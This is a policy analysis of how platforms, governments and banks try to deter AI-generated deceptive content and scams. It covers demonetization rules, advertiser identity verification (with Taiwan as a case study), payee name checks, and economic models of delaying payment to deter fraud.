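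The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, described a network of more than two dozen such channels in *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026). The channels used synthetic hosts and automated narration to imitate news programs, and occasionally included fabricated events, such as destruction that never happened. The network had close to two million subscribers. Its channels duplicated one another's material and posted in sync, which might expose them as mass-produced. A single channel run the same way would not show these signs.

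Smaller operators make videos about whatever is in the news. Indicator identified 26 channels that used false claims and AI-generated material to profit from the trial of the music producer Sean "Diddy" Combs. Their roughly 900 videos drew nearly 70 million views in a year. In Britain, more than 150 channels spread fake videos hostile to the Labour Party and drew 1.2 billion views in 2025, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *YouTube channels spreading fake, anti-Labour videos viewed 1.2bn times in 2025* (2025). Their operators seem to have wanted money more than political influence.

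On paper, YouTube's rule covers some deceptive content, since it names fake deaths and disasters. But YouTube applies the rule by judging the whole channel. Halprin said that channels with too much off-putting material can lose their pay, so a channel could post some and still be paid.

Suppose a channel has posted 100 videos. Ninety-five are ordinary commentary with 5,000 views each, and five report invented events and have 200,000 views each. The five fabricated videos get 68% of the views and presumably about that share of the income. A reviewer who checks the newest uploads will probably miss them. Checking the most-viewed videos would turn them up, but the reviewer would still have to find out that the events never happened. That takes research when the video is a polished report about a distant war, whereas anyone who watches three videos in a row can spot a repetitive template.

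Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that YouTube is also testing a survey that asks viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale. The article also reports complaints from people who make their own videos but never appear on camera. A survey like this won't detect successful deception, because a viewer who has been fooled has no reason to give a low score.

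Two YouTube channels, Screen Culture and KH Studio, give some idea of what demonetization does when the videos stay up. They mixed film clips with AI-generated scenes to make trailers for movies that didn't exist or weren't finished. YouTube stopped paying both in the spring of 2025, the trade publication Deadline reported. The channels began to label their videos as fan-made or concept trailers and got their pay back, but the labels later disappeared. In December YouTube deleted both channels, which had more than a billion views between them, according to OECD's *YouTube Shuts Down AI-Generated Fake Movie Trailer Channels* (2025).

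In this case, losing pay quickly made the two channels more honest, but only while they thought someone was checking. Although two channels are a tiny sample, the sequence fits an operator who labels content while the penalty is in force and stops once the income is secure.

### Paying for AI music

On December 4, 2026, YouTube said it would exclude fully AI-generated tracks from the payments it makes out of music subscriptions. The rule applies regardless of quality or repetition. Such tracks can still earn advertising revenue if they meet the other rules, as Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026) points out.

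The split makes some sense because subscription money is divided much like streaming services' royalty pools. YouTube said the change would keep more of that money with human artists.

Nobody can have measured the effect yet, but it will probably be small at first, for two reasons. First, a distributor usually sends a song to many services at once, and an uploader who loses one source of income at one of them has little reason to stop, since the song cost almost nothing to make. Second, the rule covers only "fully" generated songs. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, expects arguments over where YouTube draws the line, and an uploader who adds a human guitar part to a generated song may already be exempt.

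### Facebook and X

Meta pays Facebook creators according to how their posts perform. Since 2024 one program has covered photos, text and video, so a striking AI-generated image can earn money. In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024), Renee DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied 120 Facebook pages that each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. One image was among the 20 most-viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views. Many commenters did not seem to realize that the images were synthetic. Some of the pages sent readers to content farms, so they could have kept earning from ads on those sites even if Meta paid them nothing.

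In July 2025 Meta said that accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's videos, photos or text would temporarily lose access to its payment programs and reach fewer people. It also said that in the first half of the year it had acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement and removed about 10 million profiles that impersonated well-known creators. These enforcement counts would rise if Meta looked harder or if the problem got worse.

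The new rule targets copying, but a newly generated picture of an event that never happened isn't a copy of anyone's work. Meta's fact-checking program addressed falsehood directly, since pages that repeatedly shared posts rated false by outside fact-checkers could lose the right to earn money. Meta ended the program in the United States in April 2025. A few months earlier, the news organization ProPublica had found 95 Facebook pages that regularly posted invented headlines and had a combined following of more than 7.7 million. Meta removed 81 of them after ProPublica asked about them, mainly because the people running them had misrepresented who they were.

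In March 2026, fake footage of the war with Iran was spreading on X, formerly Twitter. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that month that anyone who posted an AI-generated video of armed conflict without disclosing that it was made with AI would lose their share of X's revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. X would find the videos through Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and rate, and through traces that AI tools leave in the video files.

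X's rule comes closer than YouTube's or Meta's to penalizing deception itself. A single convincing fake is enough to trigger the penalty, however varied the rest of the account is, and the poster can avoid it by disclosing that the video is AI-generated. But the rule covers only AI-generated war videos, so it misses old footage from another conflict and clips from video games, which mislead people just as well. Community Notes often appear after a video has received most of its views, and the penalty has no effect on accounts that were never in the payment program. X announced no way of measuring the result, so outsiders can't tell whether undisclosed AI war videos became rarer or only moved to accounts that weren't being paid.

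### When curl stopped paying for bug reports

The small software project curl provides the closest thing to a record of what happened when payments ended entirely. Its program transfers data over the internet and is installed on billions of devices. From 2019, the project paid a bounty to anyone who reported a genuine security flaw. By the start of 2026, it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws.

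The share of correct reports submitted to curl's bug-bounty program fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025, according to project founder Daniel Stenberg in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). Many of the bad reports were AI-written and confidently described flaws that did not exist. Volunteers spent hours disproving each one. Stenberg closed the program at the end of January 2026.

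The project paid for almost no deceptive reports, so the withheld share q was close to 100%. Fraud was still worthwhile even though so few reports earned anything, because writing one had become almost free. As a hypothetical example, if a report costs 10 cents to generate and one in 2,000 wins a $500 bounty by luck, each earns 25 cents on average. Sending thousands is then profitable, and the project's volunteers have to deal with the 1,999 that fail for each one that wins.

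Stenberg had also considered charging a fee for each report. A $5 deposit, returned for any serious report, would have ended the gamble in this example while keeping the bounty for people who found real flaws. It would also have discouraged some honest newcomers and required the project to handle the payments.

By April 2026 Stenberg was writing that junk reports had almost stopped. Unlike the platforms' announcements, this apparent success comes with a measure, the share of reports that turn out to be true. Reports were also arriving faster than ever, most of them written with AI help, and far more of them were correct. AI systems had become much better at finding real flaws during the same months, so some of the people who used to send nonsense may have had better tools. Comparing curl with similar projects that kept paying bounties would help separate the two effects.

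## Does checking identities before money moves keep deceivers out?

Identity checks keep some deceivers out, mainly those who rely on opening new accounts as fast as a platform closes the old ones. Since 2025 Taiwan has required large platforms to verify every advertiser, and scam ads have almost disappeared from the government's counts. Verification probably explains only part of the drop. Meta also found that its systems showed the blocked ads to people in other countries instead. Name checks on bank transfers seem to do less, because most scam victims send the money themselves, often to an account whose owner's name the scammer has given them.

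### What each check establishes

| Check | Who makes it | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser verification | The platform that sells the ad | A real person or company is paying for the ad | Whether the ad is true |
| Verification of people who earn from a platform | The ad network, platform or distributor that pays them | Who will receive the money | Whether the audience is real and the material honest |
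| Name check on a bank transfer | The payer's bank and the recipient's bank | The account belongs to the name the payer typed | Whether the payer should trust that person |

A scammer can pass any of these checks without forging anything. In January 2024, someone bought Google ads that appeared above the real results in searches for the phone network Lyca Mobile and led to a copycat site that stole card details. Google had verified the advertiser as "Vodafone Finance Management," a company that was on Britain's official register but had nothing to do with Vodafone, according to Which?'s *Scammer bypasses Google search as verified advertiser*. The consumer group concluded that Google seemed to confirm only that the company's details were genuine.

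Identity checks make a ban harder to escape. According to a Reuters investigation of Meta's internal documents, republished by Carrier Management, a customer needs only a user account to buy most ads on Facebook or Instagram, and opening one takes an email address or phone number and a name that nobody checks. A banned scammer can sign up again within minutes, so the account cost K in the earlier profit condition is close to zero. If the platform verifies identities, each ban uses one up, and the scammer has to borrow, rent or forge another.

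Payee verification has the same strengths and limits. Michael Smith's distributor knew how to reach him, yet he kept receiving royalties for years. Verifying identity is more useful for connecting accounts. If an ad network knew that one person collected the money from all 200 sites in the Synthetic Echo network, it could stop paying all of them after finding a problem with one.

### Taiwan's two laws

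Taiwan began its identity checks with investment ads. In 2023, scammers were using the names of well-known people, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in social media ads. A new law required platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. It also required them to remove a suspected scam ad and disclose who had paid for it within 24 hours of a police notice, according to the Taipei Times (2023). The fine was NT$120,000 (roughly $4,000) per violation, rising to NT$600,000 after the fifth.

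Police asked platforms to take down about 50,000 fraudulent ads in the second half of that year, 46,000 of them on Facebook, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Removing ads on notice is slow because someone has to spot each one first, and the advertiser can replace it for almost nothing. Meta asked for more time to comply with the law, got it, and still did not satisfy the regulators.

In July 2024 Taiwan passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which extended verification to all advertisers. It covers Google, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and the messaging app LINE, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising Platforms* (2024). Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains the duties, the main ones being in force since January 1, 2025. A platform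 must:

- verify both the advertiser and whoever funds the ad, by a method that suits the risk, such as a digital signature, a match with a bank account or a one-time password;
- name them on the ad;
- make advertisers disclose any AI-generated likeness of a person, and show this on the ad;
- remove a suspected scam ad within 24 hours of a notice, suspend the account behind it, and give the police the account's details.

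A platform that ignores a notice may also have to compensate people who lost money because of the ad. The permitted methods vary a lot in strength. A one-time password proves only that the advertiser controls a phone or inbox, which is much weaker evidence of identity than a bank account in the advertiser's name.

Taiwan's regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, so leaving would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta then rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

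Meta has paid much smaller fines. In May 2025 the ministry fined it NT$1 million over two ads that didn't identify their sponsors. In June the ministry added NT$15 million over 23 more cases, or about $22,000 each (Taipei Times, 2025). Another fine of NT$2.5 million followed after Taipei's city government reported 1,763 violations. In 1,686 of these, Meta had not been open about who the advertiser was, though it later gave the police the information (Taipei Times, 2025). Meta's fines for 2025 totaled about $590,000. The total would have been far higher if Meta had ignored the law, but the 1,686 cases suggest that its checks had gaps and that the government fined it far less than $180,000 for each one.

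### Why Taiwan reports 96% and Meta 29%

In December 2025 Taiwan's ministry told Reuters that stricter rules had cut investment scam ads by 96% and impersonation ads by 94%. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it. The table also shows newer figures from the ministry's *United Against Fraud* (2026) and reported losses. The loss figures come from Chang's *Safeguarding Capital Market Resilience* and from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where Chang works.

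| Measure | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scam ads detected per week | 77,484 (peak, 2024) | 388 (June 2026) | 99% |
| Impersonation scam ads detected per week | 38,139 (peak, 2024) | 670 (June 2026) | 98% |
| Monthly losses to fake investments | NT$8.9 billion (August 2024) | Under NT$2 billion (April 2026) | More than 77% |
| Monthly losses to all fraud | About NT$13.9 billion (August 2024) | NT$6.0 billion (November 2025) | 57% |
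| Scam ads in Meta's tests of verification | Not published | Not published | Up to 29% |

The ministry and Meta measured different things. The ministry scans advertising platforms for two kinds of high-risk ad and compares the result with the worst week of 2024. Meta looked at scam ads on its own platforms just after verification began, and 29% was the largest fall it found. Comparing with a peak exaggerates any improvement, but that can't explain much of the gap between the two results. If an ordinary week in 2024 had only a quarter as many investment scam ads as the worst one, a drop to 388 would still be a 98% fall.

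The more important difference is that Taiwan did many things at once. By July 2026, the public had reported more than 1.1 million suspected scams on a website Taiwan set up, and officials had confirmed 542,082 of them. Platforms train their detection systems on fraud patterns the government sends them, according to the digital ministry's *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*. Meta says it removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan on its own initiative between March 2024 and July 2026, starting before the duty to verify everyone.

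The timing also suggests that these other measures helped. If the ministry calculated its 96% from the same 2024 peak, about 3,100 investment scam ads a week remained in late 2025, almost a year after the verification duty began. By June 2026 there were 388 a week. The duty did not change in those months, so this further drop of nearly nine-tenths must have come from something else or from platforms getting better at carrying out the duty.

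Meta's documents give another reason to doubt that verification alone could achieve 96%. Before the 2024 law, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke at least one of its rules on false advertising or banned products. Unverified advertisers produced twice as much of this material as verified ones. On the simplest reading, verified advertisers produced a third of it, which would have remained even if Meta had permanently expelled every unverified advertiser. The 29% is lower than the two-thirds that expelling them would have removed, presumably because many offenders passed the check.

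The ministry may also miss scams that don't resemble the ones it knows. In Japan, Meta's staff worked out which searches regulators were using to find scam ads, repeated them, and deleted what they found. Scam ads became scarcer in those searches than on the platform as a whole. There is no evidence that this happened in Taiwan, but the Japanese case is a good reason to check ad counts against another source.

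Reported losses are that other source. Cheated investors reported losing less than a quarter as much in April 2026 as in August 2024, a drop that is hard to attribute to flaws in how the ministry scans for ads. Verification can't explain the whole drop either, since the stock exchange alone ran an anti-scam campaign that included a pop song, a dance challenge and 236 million ad impressions.

The law doesn't affect deceivers who don't advertise. From January to July 2025, scammers posing as police officers and prosecutors took NT$6.2 billion from 3,114 victims in Taiwan, according to the Taipei Times (2025). They phoned first, then moved to video with AI-generated police uniforms and offices. In August 2026, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA, 2026) reported that 75% of people it surveyed in Taiwan had encountered a scam in the past year. The share who had encountered one by email rose from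 37% to 44% in a year, while the share for phone calls fell from 50% to 44%. Only 23% had encountered one in a digital ad.

### Where the blocked ads went

Many advertisers on Facebook and Instagram target several countries at once, and Meta's software divides the money among them. If the law blocks an ad in Taiwan, the software spends the Taiwanese share elsewhere. Meta's staff confirmed this in tests. According to a March 2025 document, the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries," and the harm would move with it. Meta recovered much of the income it would otherwise have lost.

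Suppose a scammer divides $1,000 a week equally among ten countries, and whenever one blocks the ads, splits its share equally among the rest. If one country blocks them, the other nine get about $111 each instead of $100, an increase their regulators would hardly notice. If five block them, the rest get $200 each, and the last country without a rule would get the full $1,000. The number of victims would grow more slowly than the spending, because the same people would keep seeing the ad and the few who might fall for it would soon have done so. Total harm therefore falls as more countries adopt the rule, but each country that waits bears a growing share of it.

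A government that acts alone still protects its own people, as Taiwan did, but some of the benefit comes from pushing scams into other countries. In notes prepared for Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, staff warned that those countries would probably crack down in turn. They concluded that unless Meta enforced verification everywhere, it would mostly be moving scams elsewhere.

A Reuters reporter saw the effect when he bought ads in November 2025, using ad accounts rented through agencies. The ads promised a 10% weekly return and reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, but Meta's system would not let him target Taiwan or Singapore, he recounts in the Taipei Times.

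Thailand's newer arrangement has the same gap. Meta announced in October 2025 that advertisers it considers risky must verify themselves within seven days of a notice or they can't show ads to people in Thailand (Hyde-Carter, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*). The announcement doesn't mention stopping the same ads elsewhere.

Scams can also move from one platform to another. In Singapore, cases that began on TikTok rose 37.8% in 2025 while those on every other platform fell sharply, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026). The police credit the fall partly to safety requirements that Singapore imposed on particular platforms. Scams and cybercrime together fell by almost 25%, so any move to TikTok offset only part of the decline.

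A region-wide rule would leave the ads fewer places to go. In early December 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta had done too little to limit scam ads, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its turnover (Markovic, 2026, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*). In those findings, the Commission calls for better advertiser verification (Abdullahi, 2026, *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*). In the United States, a bill called the SCAM Act would require social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to verify advertisers.

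### Checking for a license in Britain

Google's most successful check covers more than identity. Since 2021, Google has required anyone advertising financial services to people in Britain to prove that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator, has authorized them, or that they qualify for an exemption.

The FCA searches for scam ads every day. In May 2022 its enforcement director, Mark Steward, said it had found only one on Google since the change. Microsoft's Bing had adopted the same rule with similar success, according to the House of Lords Fraud Act 2006 and Digital Fraud Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2022). But Steward also described a "waterbed effect," with scam ads becoming more common on Facebook and Instagram, where Meta had promised a similar rule but not yet introduced it.

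Google reported a "pronounced decline" in complaints about financial scam ads in *Continued investment in measures to help fight financial fraud in the UK* (2022), but gave no figure. By then it had extended the policy to ten more countries, including Taiwan, India and Germany. Steward recalled that technology companies had at first refused to change their terms for Britain alone because they would then have to do it everywhere. Google's expansion suggests that this was less of an obstacle than they claimed.

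The license check probably worked so well because the FCA keeps a register of approved firms. Although every scammer has an identity, very few have a license to sell investments. The method works only in trades that require a license. Online sneaker shops don't need one, and the fake Lyca Mobile ads of 2024 fell outside the rule because they were not for financial services. A scammer can also claim to be a firm on the register, so Google has to confirm that the applicant belongs to that firm. Which? found that Google's ordinary checks lacked this step.

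Google's wider program checks only identity. It started in 2020 and covered more than 200 countries and territories by the end of 2024, when over 90% of the ads people saw on Google came from verified advertisers, according to the trade site PPC Land. In Australia the share was 98% in 2025, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*. These shares measure the program's coverage and don't show how many scams it prevented. Google still removed 438.6 million ads and suspended 594,000 advertiser accounts in Australia that year. Some of those ads may never have reached anyone, so the removals don't prove that verification failed.

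Google's clearest published result on AI-generated scam ads comes from closing accounts. In 2024 it changed its rules so that it could suspend advertisers who impersonated public figures, and it permanently suspended more than 700,000 accounts. Google says reports of such ads fell by 90%. It credits the suspensions, though verification may have helped by making it harder for those advertisers to come back.

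### Meta's last tenth

In March 2026 Meta said that verified advertisers would supply 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The share had been 55% in 2024. Meta said the remaining 10% would come from low-risk businesses "like your local ice cream shop." The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads* reports that when journalists asked why Meta wasn't aiming for 100%, the company replied that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach." Reuters found that Meta had also been concerned about the cost of verification.

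There is a reasonable case for treating small businesses differently, because verification takes time and paperwork and brings little benefit if the advertiser really is an ice cream shop. But a real shop is hard to tell from a scammer. Both are new to Meta and may spend little, and a scammer can use AI to make photos of a shop that does not exist. A 2022 Meta analysis found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or low-quality products.

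A target based on revenue also lets a very large number of accounts go unverified. In November 2026 a Meta policy director said the company had verified half of its advertisers, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). If the other half supplied the last 10% of revenue, the average unverified advertiser would spend one-ninth as much as the average verified one. Scammers who rotate through many small accounts would fit easily into that half. Meta's 2024 revenue was $164.5 billion, nearly all of it from advertising, so the unverified 10% would be worth around $16 billion a year.

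A better verification target would cover all new advertisers and anyone selling investments or health products, whatever they spend. Meta says its plan will cover the highest-risk categories. Outsiders could test that claim by checking how many of the scam ads Meta removes came from advertisers it had judged low-risk and left unverified.

### Names on bank accounts

British banks used to send a transfer to whatever account number the customer entered and ignore the name. The largest banks introduced a name check, Confirmation of Payee, in 2020:

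1. The customer enters the recipient's name and account details.
2. The customer's bank sends them to the recipient's bank, which compares the name with the one on the account.
3. The customer sees whether the name matches, nearly matches or does not match, or that the check isn't available.
4. The customer decides whether to send the money.

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check, Verification of Payee, at no charge.

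Checking that the payee's name matches the account is most useful when a criminal secretly redirects a payment the victim already intended to make. For example, a company owes its builder €20,000, and a criminal who has broken into the builder's email sends a copy of the invoice with only the account number changed. The company enters the builder's name, the bank reports that the account belongs to someone else, and the company calls the builder. AI makes such invoices more convincing, but that doesn't help the criminal if the name on the account is wrong.

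Good measurements of how much fraud these checks prevent are scarce. In May 2022 Chris Hemsley, who ran Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, told the House of Lords Fraud Act 2006 and Digital Fraud Committee that losses to fraudsters posing as banks, tax officials or delivery firms were very large and still rising. Britons lost over £1.3 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2021, up from £1.26 billion in 2020. Losses might have grown faster without the check, and the total includes card fraud, which the check doesn't affect. But an effect large enough to reverse the trend would probably have been visible. The European check has been running for little more than a year, so it is too early to judge.

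A name check does little when the victim trusts the deceiver, because the deceiver also supplies the name. For example, a parent may hear a cloned voice say that their daughter has been arrested, then be told to pay her lawyer. The "lawyer" gives the real name of a money mule, so the bank reports a match. If the name doesn't match, the caller can say that the account belongs to the law firm's bookkeeper. The parent is more likely to believe the caller than the bank's warning, especially when mismatches also happen for harmless reasons, such as a nickname.

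In 81.8% of Singapore's scam cases in 2025, the victims made the transfers themselves. Usually the scammers never controlled the victim's account but persuaded the victim to pay. In Britain, a buyer on Facebook Marketplace gets the seller's bank details from the seller. A fraudulent seller can give completely accurate details and still never deliver the goods.

The banks' own identity checks don't prevent this either. In the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), Chris Ainsley, head of fraud risk at Santander UK, said that most accounts that receive scam money belong to people who opened them with genuine identities and then let criminals use them. Many of these people are young. When banks crack down on these accounts, some scammers collect the money in person. GASA found that 20% of scam payments in Taiwan were in cash, compared with 12% across Asia, and attributed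 this partly to pressure on fraudulent bank accounts.

Asking customers about a payment seems to work better than checking names. Santander asks customers what they are buying and where they found it. If they answer Facebook Marketplace, it tells them not to pay until they have seen the item. Ainsley said the bank stops more than 60% of this kind of fraud when the customer makes the payment or sees a warning, though he didn't separate the effect of the questions from that of other controls. In Singapore, police and banks sent 32,800 text alerts to more than 26,000 people who seemed to be in the middle of a scam. Officers also intervened with 1,266 people after banks reported suspicious transfers. The police estimate that all their interventions together prevented at least S$348 million in losses, while victims lost S$913 million.

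A verified name on the receiving account should help the police catch someone afterward, but Ainsley said it was difficult to get them to act against account holders and that they pursued only a very small percentage of these cases. A mule who doesn't expect the police to act risks little more than losing a bank account.

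## When does delaying payment deter fraud?

Delaying payment deters fraud when the payer will probably discover the fraud before paying and the fraudster has spent enough to lose money if caught. AI makes the second condition harder to meet, because a fraudster who spends almost nothing on content has almost nothing to lose. Most platforms pay within one to three months, which may be long enough to deter fraud with handmade content but is probably too short for AI-made content. Banks delay customers' transfers for a different reason, to give possible victims time to reconsider.

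### Paying late instead of fining

*Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears* (Edelman, 2009) presents the main model of payment delay. It concerns affiliates, independent website owners who earn a commission when they send a retailer a customer who buys something. Some affiliates cheat, for example by cookie-stuffing, which makes the retailer's system record a click that the shopper never made. Retailers work with thousands of affiliates they have never met, and fining or suing one is rarely practical. Economists call such people "judgment-proof." But the retailer pays affiliates only after they have done the work, so it can punish them by not paying.

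According to Edelman's *Delaying Payment to Deter Online Advertising Fraud* (2008), a retailer that caught a cheat usually expelled him and kept the current month's commission, but treated earlier payments as gone for good. A cheat therefore risked very little. If the retailer paid three months late, a caught cheat would lose three months' commission instead of one, and the retailer would have longer to catch him. As an illustration, Edelman suggests a 50% chance of catching a cheat in one month and an 80% chance in three. The cheat still has to pay his own costs, such as buying visitors from a spyware company, so he can end up with a loss.

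The model works like this:

1. The retailer can't tell honest affiliates from cheats, so it offers everyone the same delay and the same rate of pay, which includes a bonus for waiting.
2. Each affiliate knows whether he intends to cheat, and decides whether to join.
3. As time passes, the retailer may discover who is cheating.
4. When payment falls due, it pays everyone it hasn't caught.

The delay works if the bonus is large enough for honest affiliates to accept the wait, cheats expect to lose money by joining, and the retailer saves more by keeping cheats out than it pays in bonuses. Whether one delay can meet all three conditions depends on how many affiliates cheat, how quickly the retailer finds them, and how impatient each side is for its money.

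Edelman applied the model to data from a large affiliate network and estimated that the best delay would have eliminated 71% of fraud without lowering profit, but the network never tried the delay. According to Chief Marketer's *How To Reduce Affiliate Fraud*, the network had 4,357 affiliates in 2007, and the delay would have been two to four months.

Delaying payment can save a network money even after it pays honest affiliates bonuses for waiting. In an invented example, a network pays $90,000 a month to honest affiliates and $10,000 to cheats. Honest affiliates want 2% extra for each month they wait, so a three-month delay costs the network about $5,600 a month in bonuses. It earns about $1,400 in interest on the money it holds, so the net cost is $4,200. If the delay eliminates 71% of the fraud, the network saves $7,100, which is more than the delay costs. But if cheats took only $5,000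 of the $100,000, the delay would cost more than it saved. The network breaks even when cheats take about 6% of the payments.

### How cheap content lengthens the wait

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how the necessary delay depends on the cheat's costs. Suppose a payer finds fraud at a constant rate λ (lambda) per month. The chance that a fraudulent account is still undiscovered after a delay of D months is e^(−λD), so the payer withholds a share q = 1 − e^(−λD) of the fraudulent income. If λ is 0.35, the payer catches about 30% of fraudulent accounts with a one-month delay and 75% with a four-month delay.

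In the earlier profit condition, fraud pays if (1 − q)R is greater than C + K, where R is revenue, C the cost of content and K the cost of the account. Fraud therefore stops paying when

e^(−λD) < (C + K)/R

or, solving for the delay, when D > ln(R/(C + K))/λ. If the fraudster's costs are half of his revenue, a delay of about two months is enough. If they are 5% of revenue, it takes about eight and a half months.

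The table applies this to accounts that each bring in $1,500. The last column uses a detection rate close to Edelman's example of a 50% chance of detection in the first month.

| Operation | Costs as a share of revenue | Delay needed if λ = 0.35 | Delay needed if λ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made content ($700), $200 account | 60% | 1.5 months | 0.7 months |
| AI-made content ($20), $800 account | 55% | 1.7 months | 0.9 months |
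| AI-made content ($20), $200 account | 15% | 5.5 months | 2.7 months |
| AI-made content ($20), $55 account | 5% | 8.6 months | 4.3 months |

When fraudsters switch to AI-made content, the payment delay needed to deter them more than triples, from 1.5 months to 5.5. The payer can shorten it by finding fraud faster or by making accounts harder to get. Doubling the detection rate shortens the delay less than raising the cost of an account from $200 to $800 does.

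The table understates the delay the payer needs because it assumes that each account earns money only once. Suppose instead that an account earns $1,500 every month until the payer discovers it. At a λ of 0.35, the account lasts almost three months on average, so its $200 cost is about $70 a month. The AI-made operation then costs $90 a month to run, and the payer needs a delay of 8 months instead of 5.5 to deter it.

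Assuming a constant detection rate is also optimistic for long delays. A payer that catches half of the remaining cheats each month will have caught 87.5% after three months, compared with 80% in Edelman's illustration. His lower number makes sense if the clumsiest cheats are caught first and the rest are harder to find.

The bonus also grows with the delay. At 2% a month, it is about 6% for three months and 19% for eight and a half months. Cheats who escape detection collect it too, but if they are as impatient as honest partners, it only compensates them for waiting and doesn't change the condition for deterrence. Cheats who are more impatient than honest partners are easier to deter.

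Each extra month of waiting exposes fewer fraudulent accounts than the one before. At a λ of 0.35, the first month exposes about 30 of every 100, the fifth about 7 and the ninth about 2. In *Only Time Will Tell*, a study of deferred pay in general, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) find that the best time to pay someone balances what the payer learns by waiting against the payee's impatience and need for a steady income. A platform could therefore rarely justify an eight-month delay for everyone, even if it would deter fraud.

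### What the 71% depends on

Edelman estimated that delaying payment by two to four months would eliminate 71% of fraud by affiliates in 2007, many of whom had to pay for the traffic they used to cheat. He warned that affiliates with unusually high profit margins are particularly hard to deter, and AI gives fraudsters such margins. There is no good reason to expect the same delay to eliminate as much of the fraud that uses AI-made content.

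The model also assumes that the payer eventually finds most fraud. That is reasonable for bots and stuffed cookies, which leave traces. But when real people read an invented news story, the ad network may never see anything wrong. If the network never discovers one scheme in five, the chance of escaping can't fall below 20%, however long the delay, and an operation with costs of 15% of revenue stays profitable.

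Delaying payment deters fraud only if fraudsters also can't easily return under another name. *Affiliate Marketing Abuses* (Edelman 2012), a set of industry conference slides, lists stopping such re-registration among the requirements for supervising affiliates. It also proposes delaying payment to affiliates who are new, who are evasive about themselves, or who send visitors without the usual record of where they came from. This is better than delaying everyone's payments, because established partners then need no bonus for waiting. A patient fraudster could behave well until the payer shortens the delay, but months of good behavior would take time and money.

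The most practical objection to delaying payment is competition. A former sales director at the ad network AzoogleAds, writing in Chief Marketer, thought Edelman's findings had merit but that the plan was unrealistic. He argued that a network that made affiliates wait two to four months would soon lose them to one that paid faster, and that the plan could work only if all advertisers adopted it. He also worried that an advertiser short of money would falsely call good sales fraudulent to avoid paying for them. In theory, a bonus for waiting would keep affiliates from leaving, but those who have already paid for their advertising may be unable to wait, however large the bonus. The model doesn't account for false fraud claims, and a longer delay gives a dishonest payer more money to keep.

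Payment terms in 2008 suggest that competition for affiliates affected how quickly networks paid. Edelman found that some networks took 60 to 90 days to pay and others only a week. Clickbooth paid weekly if an affiliate earned more than $5,000 a week, and CPA Empire if an affiliate earned more than $1,000. Those rules rewarded the affiliates every network wanted to keep, but a successful cheat would also qualify. LinkShare paid weekly under one program too, but required extra verification, including a legal name and tax number. LinkShare's approach is easier to defend because verification makes it harder for an expelled cheat to return.

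Edelman's bonus compensates people for waiting, whereas the higher pay in *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* compensates them for honest clicks that a strict filter rejects. A network that combined a long delay with strict detection would probably need to pay extra for both the wait and the rejected clicks.

### How long platforms wait

Platforms pay on fixed schedules, generally without a bonus. Under Google's *Payment timelines for AdSense*, which covers websites and YouTube channels, Google totals each month's earnings early in the next month and pays between the 21st and the 26th. Money earned on June 1 arrives about seven weeks later, and money earned on June 30 about three weeks later. In 2008 Google paid about 30 days after the end of the month, so the schedule has hardly changed even though content has become nearly free to produce.

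Amazon's *When will I get paid?* says that its self-publishing service pays about 60 days after the end of the month in which it reports a sale, or 90 days for Expanded Distribution. CD Baby's *When will I start to see revenue in my account* tells musicians to expect streaming income one to three months after the plays, and DistroKid's *How and When Do I Get Paid* says that most services' payments appear about three months after a release.

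The table takes the middle of each range and again assumes a detection rate of 0.35 a month.

| Payer | Time between earning and payment | Fraudulent accounts caught in time |
|---|---|---|
| Google (AdSense and YouTube) | 3 to 8 weeks | 36% |
| CD Baby | 1 to 3 months | 50% |
| Amazon, ordinary book sales | 2 to 3 months | 58% |
| DistroKid | About 3 months | 65% |
| Amazon, Expanded Distribution | 3 to 4 months | 71% |

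In the example, a payer has to catch 40% of accounts to deter the hand-made operation and 85% to deter the AI-made one with a $200 account. Every payer except Google waits long enough to deter the hand-made operation, and none waits long enough to deter the AI-made one. Real detection rates are not public and surely differ between companies. Google may find bots faster than a music distributor does, so it may need a shorter delay.

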